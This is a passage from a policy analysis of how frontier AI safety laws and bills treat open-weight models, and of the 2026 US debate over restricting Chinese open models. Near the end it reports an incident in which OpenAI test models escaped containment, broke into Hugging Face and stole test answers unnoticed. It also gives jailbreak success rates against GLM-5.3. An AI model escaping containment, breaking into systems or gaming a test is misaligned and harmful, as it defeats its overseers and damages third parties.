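The amendments are also evidence, because they resolved some of the open-source complaints while the bill's sponsors stayed the same. They won a few people over. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum with many libertarian admirers, wrote that later versions had resolved his two main concerns, one of which was that the shutdown rule might in practice ban open source. But few prominent critics followed him. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* still predicted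 that large open models would be hard to develop or use in California, because developers would have to prevent harmful changes to them.

For some critics, open source was one objection among many. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, wrote that he was "not wedded to open-source frontier AI". He disliked the new liability because software developers have traditionally been able to disclaim responsibility for what they give away, which he thought had helped open-source software succeed. His more basic objection was that governments should respond to known facts, and Hinton's fears were not enough. Fully exempting open weights would not have addressed that objection.

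Mowshowitz would say that critics kept complaining because they opposed any regulation and had found a slogan that worked. But developers of open models could sincerely object to the duty of care for modified copies, which survived every amendment. First impressions may also have mattered. For four months the bill's wording had left unclear whether developers must be able to shut down other people's copies, and someone who learned that in April may not have read the new version in August.

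### What a conditional bill can show about a blanket one

SB 1047 does not directly show how much support safety legislation would lose by opposing every frontier open-weight release, because neither the bill nor its sponsors' public case for it took that position. The bill let developers publish any model they had tested and reasonably judged safe enough. The sponsors also negotiated exceptions for open-source developers and advertised them, which they would have had little reason to do if they opposed all open frontier models.

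The case shows that a safety law can get a reputation for banning open source without banning it. This gives some support to advocates of a harder line, because if critics call a moderate bill a ban anyway, asking for a real ban may add little opposition. By this reasoning, Wiener's concessions narrowed the bill and persuaded hardly anyone who mattered.

But SB 1047 could have faced much more opposition if it had banned open weights. Anthropic would hardly have endorsed a ban that so obviously served its commercial interests, and Musk, who had sued OpenAI for abandoning its promise of openness, would have found one awkward to support. The privacy committee had told some of the 48 Assembly members who voted for the bill that open-source developers had nothing to fear from it, which nobody could have said about a ban. If even a few of those members had needed that reassurance, the margin would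 have shrunk. The bill needed 41 votes to pass the Assembly, so it could have lost seven and still passed.

A bill can also get a reputation from its backers, if developers expect them to press for tighter limits later. Some safety advocates' blanket opposition to frontier open-weight releases could have hurt a conditional bill like SB 1047 in this way, and it may explain part of the distrust among the libertarians whom Ngo saw turning against the bill. Confirming this would require finding critics who opposed the bill because of who supported it and would have accepted the same text from somebody else. Li, Lofgren and Ball all gave reasons based on the text.

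The defeat did not clearly end the movement's influence in Sacramento. In a statement that Senator Scott Wiener's office released after the veto, Calvin said the bill had "inspired a national movement for action on AI safety". A sponsor would probably say that anyway, but Newsom signed a narrower Wiener bill, SB 53, a year later.

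## What have exemptions for open models bought, and what have they cost?

SB 53 and several other frontier AI laws and bills are less demanding for open-weight developers than SB 1047 would have been. Among the laws compared here, only the European Union's has an explicit exemption for open models. The American ones limit the burden on open models by covering only very large developers or by leaving out duties that nobody who publishes weights could perform. It is hard to tell how many critics these concessions won over, because legislators usually dropped other duties at the same time.

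### Europe's exemption by name

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives providers of general-purpose AI models four basic duties. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes the weights and some information about the model's design and use, needs only the copyright policy and the summary.

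This concession is modest, and the European Commission interprets it narrowly. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or, like Meta's Llama licence, requires companies with very many users to ask permission.

The exemption also does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10^25 operations. Above that limit, an open developer has the same duties as a closed one. It must test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model, but the order could not remove copies people have already downloaded.

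In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for such models, and the French start-up Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models, also lobbied against them. All the member states accepted the final text a few months later. Mistral later signed the voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, but in the same month its chief executive joined other business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in applying the Act. Meta refused to sign the code. The exemption may have helped the Act pass, but it did not lead open developers to defend the law. The 10^25 limit probably helped Mistral more than the exemption did, because the expensive duties apply only above it.

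The limit also leaves out some very capable models. Epoch AI estimates that the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 each took fewer than 10^25 operations to train. The Commission can still designate a model below the limit as a systemic risk if it is capable enough.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California offers the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. Li, Chayes and Cuéllar, the advisers Newsom named when he vetoed SB 1047, led a working group on frontier AI. Its final report, in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders check their claims, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of serious incidents. The report took no position on any bill, but Scott Wiener wrote many of its ideas into SB 53, which Newsom signed that September.

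SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Every developer of such a model must publish a short report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law makes no exception for open weights, and its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify. But open developers can meet all of its requirements.

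| Subject | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Ability to shut down copies the developer controls | No duty |
| Testing before release | Required | The developer describes its own methods and must follow them |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, unless the developer's own framework rules it out |
| Copies that others modify | Reasonable care required | No duty |
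| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10 percent of the cost of training computation | $1 million |

Several opponents of SB 1047 changed their positions. Li, Chayes and Cuéllar issued a joint statement welcoming SB 53 as a step towards the principles in their report, even though Li's op-ed had badly damaged the earlier bill. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 before the final vote. OpenAI and Meta spoke approvingly of it after Newsom signed it. Open-source groups did not mount a campaign like the one in August 2024.

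Business lobbies changed their positions less. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet still opposed the bill. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs said the bill had thoughtful provisions for start-ups but objected that it regulated how developers build the technology.

OpenAI sold mainly closed models and had little reason to care about copies running on other people's computers, so the open-source terms can hardly explain why it softened its position. It more likely did so because Wiener dropped the duty of care, the audits and the large fines. For Li and the open-source groups, ending developers' responsibility for modified copies may well have been decisive. Wiener gave each group what it most wanted in the same bill, so nobody can know whether the professors would have accepted a law that kept mandatory testing.

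Other things also changed between the two bills. Newsom had given the critics a year to work out what they could accept, and people tend to like rules they helped to write. CAIS's lobbying arm was no longer a sponsor, and a newer group, the Secure AI Project, had joined the two remaining sponsors. If some developers had distrusted SB 1047 because of its backers, the change of sponsors alone could have reassured them.

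The working group wrote that evidence of weapons risks had also grown between its March draft and its June report. The largest companies were preparing similar documents for the EU, so California's version added little work. Any of these could explain part of the new support, and together they make SB 53 weak evidence that sparing open models wins allies.

### New York and Massachusetts

New York's RAISE Act helps distinguish between the explanations. When the legislature passed it in June 2025, the bill already lacked the terms that had most upset open developers. It had no shutdown requirement and did not hold a company responsible for models that others had fine-tuned. But it forbade releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

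Industry groups lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or rewrite this bill, and Leading the Future made the bill's co-author, Alex Bores, its first target. If open-source terms had been the main obstacle, the bill should have faced fairly little opposition.

Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to make it similar to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on dangerous releases and cut fines by 90%. The law takes effect in January 2027, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have to comply, both expressed support for the amended law, but Leading the Future, an AI industry super PAC, still spent millions against Bores the following spring.

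In Massachusetts, companies had two versions of a frontier law to choose from in the same summer. State senator Barry Finegold had worked on the subject since at least 2025, when a committee reported his bill on AI models and safety, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 2630* (2025). The Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reports that the Senate attached AI rules to a $575.4 million borrowing package in July 2026. One proposed amendment, the Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require large frontier developers to publish an overall assessment of the catastrophic risks they pose.

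According to Axios, Anthropic endorsed a version that required independent testing every six months, public reports on the findings, and civil penalties that the state attorney general could seek in court. A few weeks later OpenAI endorsed a bill with none of these. By September, Anthropic and safety groups supported the Senate's terms while OpenAI and Google opposed them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, which gives the testing interval as four months rather than six.

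The two versions differed over testing and penalties, not over open weights. Massachusetts is better evidence than California about what influences a closed company's position, because the state, governor and month were practically the same for both versions. It is weaker evidence about academics or volunteer developers. OpenAI may also have endorsed the weaker bill mainly to stop the stronger one, in which case support for even the weaker bill is less solid than it looks.

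Illinois had a similar split over liability. Munis (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills there in April, and that the bill OpenAI backed would have limited the liability of frontier developers.

The Massachusetts terms may not survive. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562* proposed a frontier transparency law in the House too, but the package that the House passed by 148 votes to 2 contains no such rules. Negotiators from both chambers have been trying to reconcile the versions since 30 July (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). If they fail before the session ends on 5 January 2027, the package dies.

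### What the two federal bills ask of open developers

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft's most disputed feature, a temporary block on state AI laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft came after Illinois passed a frontier safety bill.

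The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) lists industry, civil society and labour groups among the draft's opponents. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI came out against it within hours.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill on 23 July. The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has no exemption for open weights. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sets three levels of duty:

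- Every developer of such a model must publish a report when it releases one, and must report critical safety incidents.
- A developer that has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for a yearly audit.
- With revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, it must also hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether its safety measures are adequate, and that organisation must report at least every six months.

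In practice, the bill does not restrict open models from volunteers, university labs or anyone whose models stay below the training limit. But a company the size of Meta would face the full set of duties if it published a model above the limit. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had not yet read the bill properly, wrote as if it restricted no open models in practice.

A few clauses deal with weights directly. The bill lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a change that may call for a new risk assessment, so a company that sells access to a model and later publishes its weights might have to produce another report. But the duty to guard against theft applies only to "nonpublic" weights, so developers need not protect weights they have published.

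The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the release or use of a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals. An order covers modified versions of the model but binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. The secretary could therefore stop a company from distributing a model, but someone independently running a downloaded copy could apparently continue.

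This procedure would give open developers some protection, because the bill makes it the only way federal officials can restrict a frontier developer's model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who tried another route could lose in court.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a narrower bill by Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, applies to companies that offer AI through a hosted service and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if the computation used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million. These companies must be able to cut off users and shut the system down, and must report incidents such as a model resisting shutdown. A developer that only publishes weights has no duties under the bill. But a cloud company that earned enough by selling access to a large open model could have these duties, and it can switch off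 its own servers.

Lieu has not presented open models as the target. In August, he said the bill was urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

| Law or bill | Who has the main duties | What it asks of someone who publishes weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10^25 operations | Copyright policy and data summary; above the limit, everything a closed provider must do | Duties apply since August 2025 |
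| SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same disclosure and reporting as closed developers | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three levels by revenue and spending | Same as closed developers | Introduced July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Hosted services with $500 million in revenue | Nothing, unless it also runs such a service | Introduced July 2026 |
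| Massachusetts Senate terms | Large frontier developers | Independent tests and public reports | In negotiation until 5 January 2027 |

Neither federal bill is close to passing. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER Act and shows it pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the AI bills approved by House committees had reached the floor by mid-September.

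### Could a regulator take the concession back?

The FRONTIER Act would let a new under secretary at the Commerce Department "increase" its limits on computation, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Raising the limits would take developers out of the law, and bringing smaller ones in would require another act of Congress. The bill's text therefore contradicts critics who said it spared open source only until some future official changed the limits. The under secretary would have other important powers, such as setting minimum standards for safety frameworks and defining which changes to a model need a new report, but these would affect only developers already above the limits.

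The objection fits the Kill Switch Act much better. The bill requires the Department of Homeland Security to redefine which companies and technologies the law covers, within 90 days and then every year. The department must consider, among other factors, how a developer makes a model's weights available. Officials could treat open release as a reason to exempt a model, since nobody can switch off a downloaded copy, or as a reason to cover it. If open models were covered, their developers could comply only by not publishing the weights.

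Mowshowitz noticed this in *AI #179 Part 2* and expected open-source advocates to be "paranoid" about it. He replied that a White House determined to ban open models already has the means, so the bill would change nothing. That argument is incomplete, because Stout found several legal obstacles to using existing powers against a free model file. Even if Mowshowitz is right, a developer might reasonably object to giving the government an easier way to ban open models.

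Lieu could remove the worry by stating in the bill that no rule under it may require developers to control copies they do not host. He would lose almost nothing, because the bill is about hosted services. If critics still called the bill a ban, that would be good evidence for Mowshowitz's view that their objection was never about the text.

Other laws fall in between. The European Commission can change the 10^25 limit itself. California's technology department can only recommend changes to SB 53, and the legislature has to vote on them.

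### Publishing a dangerous model would often still be legal

SB 1047 would probably have forbidden a large developer from publishing a model's weights if the developer's own tests showed that the model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. So would the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed.

SB 53 would not stop a developer from releasing a model it had found to be risky, unless the developer had promised in its own framework to hold such models back. The developer would have to publish a summary of the risk, and it could still face an ordinary lawsuit if people died. Those are real deterrents for a company with shareholders, but the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier model. The amended RAISE Act similarly leaves the release decision to the developer.

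The FRONTIER Act goes further because it would let the commerce secretary intervene, but an order would do little good once the weights were published. The bill requires a report "before, or concurrently with" release, so a developer could publish the warning and the weights on the same day. Mowshowitz also points out that the bill doesn't require developers to reduce catastrophic risk below any particular level. EU law requires providers above the limit to reduce systemic risks, not merely describe them, which makes it the strictest of the laws in force, despite its exemption.

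Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review of frontier models apparently leaves out open-weight ones. He gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that broke into an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta plans to publish the weights of the model's successor. MacCarthy objects that a complete exemption would let Meta skip the review that a closed model would face, even though the danger of a model attacking other people's systems does not depend on who holds the weights.

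Testers can measure an open model with its safeguards already removed, which would show them what the public is about to receive. That knowledge matters more for an open release than for a closed one. This is a better answer than MacCarthy's to a common defence of the exemption, which holds that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can strip them out. MacCarthy replies that people can also weaken the safeguards of closed models, and that this is no reason to omit safeguards in the first place. His reply is only partly convincing, since stripping a downloaded model is much easier.

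### Mowshowitz's dilemma

Mowshowitz argues that a bill cannot both let anyone publish any open model, whatever the government decides, and deal with catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks. He tells opponents of safety laws to "pick at most one". Unless officials have some power to stop a dangerous release, anyone can download the model, but critics can describe a law that grants this power as a possible ban on open source.

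This argument holds for misuse of a published model, and different drafting can't solve the problem. It is less convincing for catastrophic risk as a whole. The model that broke into Hugging Face in July was a closed OpenAI model, so a law that did not cover open weights could still have required better containment. Governments can also protect likely targets, for instance by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

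On hacking, Mowshowitz himself says defenders might fix enough security flaws in time when open models reach the level of Claude Mythos. But he expects the same race to fix flaws to start again with each stronger model, and under a law with no power over releases, defenders would have to win it every time.

The dilemma also matters less in practice because few of the groups worth persuading insist on absolute freedom to publish. CDT wanted officials to watch for models that significantly increase the risk of weapons, EFF accepted that limited rules may become justified, and NTIA kept the option of restricting some models. They asked for evidence and clear limits, which a law that restricts releases in defined cases can supply. A law against misuse can't guarantee that no release will ever be illegal, so further concessions to people who want that guarantee are probably wasted.

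He is right that many people online and some investors attack bills as bans even when they spare open models. But not everyone who opposed SB 1047 does this. Li and Newsom both supported a later bill, and they had more influence on California's law than anyone posting about the FRONTIER Act.

### When a concession dilutes a law

Removing a duty does not always weaken a law. If a bill requires developers to shut down copies of a model on other people's computers, they can comply only by never publishing the model. If the bill drops that requirement but keeps a test for dangerous capabilities, developers can publish harmless models and the law still covers dangerous ones. Wiener's June 2024 amendments to SB 1047 worked this way. They gave up little safety and answered an objection from people who might have supported the bill.

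Dropping the testing requirement as well gives up much more, and the extra support it wins comes largely from companies. OpenAI's choices in Massachusetts and the rewriting of the RAISE Act both suggest this. Open developers can test their models and publish the results, so neither duty amounts to a ban on open weights. A sponsor who gives up testing in the name of open source may be giving OpenAI and Google a concession that Hugging Face never needed. Hugging Face told NTIA in 2024 that it wanted safety requirements for developing models.

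A sponsor can check whether an exemption would reduce opposition by asking for something in return. If a university lab or a civil-liberties group says publicly that it will drop its opposition once a particular clause is removed, the sponsor knows what the concession should gain and from whom. Amending a bill in the hope that criticism will fade is riskier, as Wiener found in 2024, because critics can accept the amendment and then raise another objection.

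A diluted law can still be worth passing if legislators can strengthen it later, and SB 53 gives some support for this. The FRONTIER Act, introduced less than a year after Newsom signed SB 53, reuses its definitions and adds yearly audits, outside assessors and emergency orders. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the act as a national framework for the most advanced models. The Massachusetts Senate also went beyond SB 53.

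The FRONTIER Act would also make such improvements harder. It would stop states from imposing new disclosure, auditing or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. The June draft would have blocked state laws for three years, but this bill sets no end date. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, calls even the draft "net-negative as written" because he thought its preemption of state laws outweighed its benefits, though he considers it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed. If Congress passed a weak version and the under secretary then raised the thresholds, no state could require the tests that Massachusetts is now considering.

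## What happened when restricting open weights became a live proposal in 2026?

The American safety laws and bills of 2024 to 2026 left most open models alone. The US government came closest to banning any in July 2026, when officials worried about China considered cutting American companies off from Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies campaigned against the idea and directed much of their anger at Anthropic, which said it had never asked for a ban.

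### A proposal from national-security officials

Parts of the Trump administration had been trying to restrict Chinese open models since 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several attempts. The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have cut off American access to them without a licence. It also drafted rules against their models under its supply-chain powers. The White House considered requiring American companies that hosted Chinese models to guarantee security and accept liability for any breach. The National Security Agency considered advising companies against using the models. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all of these efforts.

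By July 2026 some of those officials had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and the government had grown more worried about hacking. In late June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) inferred that the agencies believed nobody could keep AI hacking abilities from criminals any longer. That belief supports stronger defences more than it supports a ban. Before Kimi K3 appeared, Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open source AI models* reported that the administration might still act on its concerns about China and open-source AI.

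Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights on the 27th, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Within days, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them. On 20 July, Axios reported that the model had revived efforts to impose a ban.

The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises New York Times reporting on the debate that followed. The debate involved Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Susie Wiles, who runs President Trump's White House staff. Their options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

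The officials' reasons had little to do with the safety movement's. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of stealing American technology by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day. Other officials wanted to draw attention to possible backdoors in Chinese models. These concerns wouldn't apply to an open frontier model from Meta or Nvidia, but someone who opposes every frontier open-weight release would object to that model too.

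Safety organisations play no part in the decisions in either account. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #179 Part 2*, accordingly dismissed the industry's campaign as "pushback against an agenda that mostly doesn't exist". Leicht thought nobody was trying to ban open source, but that governments would not tolerate some risks spreading to everyone.

He was right about the safety movement but understated what the officials were considering. Most of the movement stayed neutral, as Scott Alexander wrote in an essay responding that August. But a rule about China would still have taken most of the strongest open models away from American start-ups and universities.

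### What the companies signed

On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signers argued that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own, lower prices through competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. On safety, they argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They added that outsiders can examine an open model and develop better safeguards for it.

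The signers admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because modified copies are difficult to trace or reverse. They thought prohibition was the wrong response because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, and not to treat all distillation as theft, which was the main accusation against Moonshot.

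As the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* points out, the letter does not mention China or suggest that all models should be open. Its signers wrote about "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and using cheaper specialised models for everything else. Companies could sign without promising to publish anything, and several signers mainly sell closed models.

Counts of the letter's signers vary by date because companies kept joining. The original letter had 25. Cybersecurity Dive counted 76 around 27 July, after Google and OpenAI had joined over the weekend. The programmer Simon Willison counted 235 on 2 August (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026), and *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) gives more than 270 for 3 August.

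On 27 July Nvidia also launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose 37 founding companies planned to develop open tools for cyber defence. The founders wrote that "blanket restrictions on open frontier AI systems" would weaken defenders and concentrate power in a few closed providers. But they wanted "rigorous evaluation" and clear rules against malicious use. A supporter of conditional release could accept all of this and might ask only whether the evaluation would be compulsory.

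Of the four groups whose support a safety law might lose, only developers are well represented among the signers of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its longer list of signers includes EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, but no university, civil-liberties group or libertarian think tank. Mozilla and CDT's 2024 letter to NTIA had signers from all four groups.

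The letter was written for companies to sign, so these absences are little evidence of what the missing groups thought. Some of their members gave their own views that summer. Suresh Venkatasubramanian worried that research would suffer without the Chinese models, and EFF objected to export controls on Anthropic's closed models. Both reached conclusions close to the letter's without having chips or software to sell, so their views are better evidence of lost allies than many more corporate signatures would be.

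### Commercial interests on both sides

Forlini (2026) argued in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that everyone who spoke against a ban had a business reason to do so. Nvidia gains from having many small customers for its chips, as Artzi also pointed out. Replit, which sells a programming tool built on other companies' models, saves money when those models are cheap. Its president told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

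Some signers used Chinese models themselves. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters article, reports that DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi and that the developers of the coding tool Cursor built one of their models on a version of Kimi. SpaceX, another signer, has bought Cursor's maker.

OpenAI's signature is harder to explain, because the company competes with open models. The New York Times reported that it had joined Anthropic in pressing for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned in July that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have feared that the government would decide which models companies can offer, after officials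 effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market in June. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI signed because it had nothing to lose and would be on the popular side.

Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the New York Times that the dispute was a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry", mostly about money and market power. His explanation is persuasive for the largest companies, but a commercial motive does not make an argument wrong. Mozilla and EleutherAI had made much the same case to NTIA in 2024, long before Kimi K3 put any company's prices at risk. A legislator who sees 270 names has to distinguish the few signatories that held this view all along from the many whose costs would rise under a ban.

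The distinction affects what safety advocates can achieve by making concessions. Nvidia would want plentiful, cheap models even if no safety advocate had criticised an open release, so advocates would gain little from it by softening their tone. EleutherAI has no comparable product to protect and might respond to a well-drafted exemption.

### Amodei's denial

Late on 27 July Anthropic published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models and explained why he thought one would not help. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build models more powerful than America's and use them to gain lasting military superiority or repress its own people. He said it would not matter whether such a government published its weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one it kept secret.

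His second fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open models could be riskier than closed ones in this respect, but that banning American businesses from using them would not reduce the danger, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

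Amodei asked for three measures instead:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory safety testing before release. He praised proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

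He agreed with the July letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in some uses and give customers more control. But he doubted the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers. He gave the counterexample of biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while defending against it would take years. He wanted testing to settle such questions.

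David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, had already accused the closed companies of seeking regulatory capture. On 19 July he wrote that they "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". An Axios report gives this some support. A source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models every three to five months. But the source was anonymous, and Axios did not name the companies or allies. Amodei denied seeking a ban on open weights "as a category", which does not rule out policies that would hold back many of the best open models. The New York Times report about lobbying against Chinese rivals is compatible with his denial, because controls on chips and distillation would also hurt those rivals.

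A critic can also reply that mandatory testing amounts to a ban. Amodei did not say what should happen to an open model that fails. If the government could forbid the release of models that fail, and testers assumed that users would remove the safeguards, it could block every open model with dangerous abilities. Andrew Ng's newsletter expressed a similar suspicion in *When guardrails go wrong*, which accused closed companies of lobbying to "hamstring" their open competitors and endorsed the investor Bill Gurley's view that open source is a business strategy, "not a danger to be licensed and contained".

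The reply is correct about a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus, which Amodei plainly would not want anyone to publish, but wrong about the smaller models most developers use, which he would leave untested. Both sides could therefore describe the proposal accurately and still disagree about whether to call it a ban.

The denial did not help Anthropic much. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* described the company as the most prominent holdout from the industry's campaign and reported that its refusal to sign had fuelled accusations against it. Forlini reported the denial accurately but added that Amodei had "subtly undermined" the letter. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review still presented the debate in October as a contest between Huang, who wanted more open models, and Amodei, who favoured caution.

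Anthropic is a poor stand-in for the safety movement, though, because it sells closed models, which gives people a reason to disbelieve it. A university researcher or non-profit saying the same thing might be more convincing. Amodei also spoke up only after several days of criticism, when many people had already made up their minds.

The quarrel may have harmed other safety advocates anyway. Mowshowitz describes critics who imagined that a conspiracy of "doomers", centred on Anthropic, had taken control of the White House to ban open source. He is mocking his opponents and may exaggerate, but if many developers did think this way, they would have blamed even a carefully neutral non-profit for a plan that came from the Treasury and the Commerce Department.

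### One attack, opposite lessons

On 16 July, the day Kimi K3 appeared, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous attacker had broken into its systems. Days later OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. The Center for AI Safety explains that OpenAI had removed the guardrails from GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, then put both in an isolated environment to test their hacking skills. The models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Nobody had told them to do this, and OpenAI did not notice for several days.

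Supporters of open weights pointed out that the attackers were closed models, while an open model, GLM-5.2, had helped Hugging Face investigate. Ng's newsletter welcomed the timing, because the incident showed how open models help defenders just when lobbying against them was most intense. Nvidia's alliance cited the same incident when it launched.

The Center for AI Safety concluded that companies cannot reliably contain their most capable models, and that more such escapes are likely unless AI development slows. That conclusion applies whether or not a company plans to publish the weights. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* instead connected the attack to Amodei's warning that nobody can revoke a model after its release. Sam Altman told reporters at the Capitol that OpenAI had permanently deactivated the rogue model, which it could do because nobody else had a copy.

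Ball thought the most revealing division in AI policy was between people who thought the letter was that week's most important event and people who thought the Hugging Face attack was. The attack is better evidence for rules on internal testing than for rules on publishing weights, which fits Ngo's advice to leave open source alone.

On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about the danger of automating AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to pace that automation deliberately. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, days after OpenAI signed the letter in favour of open weights. People could evidently support a coordinated slowdown without first agreeing about open models.

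### GLM-5.3 and a supporter's second thoughts

On 14 August, the Chinese developer Z.ai said that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners helped it evaluate the model during the delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under a permissive licence. The company had carried out a mild form of staged release without an American law requiring it. On 17 August, three weeks after OpenAI signed the July letter, its president, Greg Brockman, responded by warning about open models whose hacking skills approach the best available.

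On 17 September CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking. On 29 September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They found that the model could build complete software exploits without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that GLM-5.3's release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, although defenders could benefit too.

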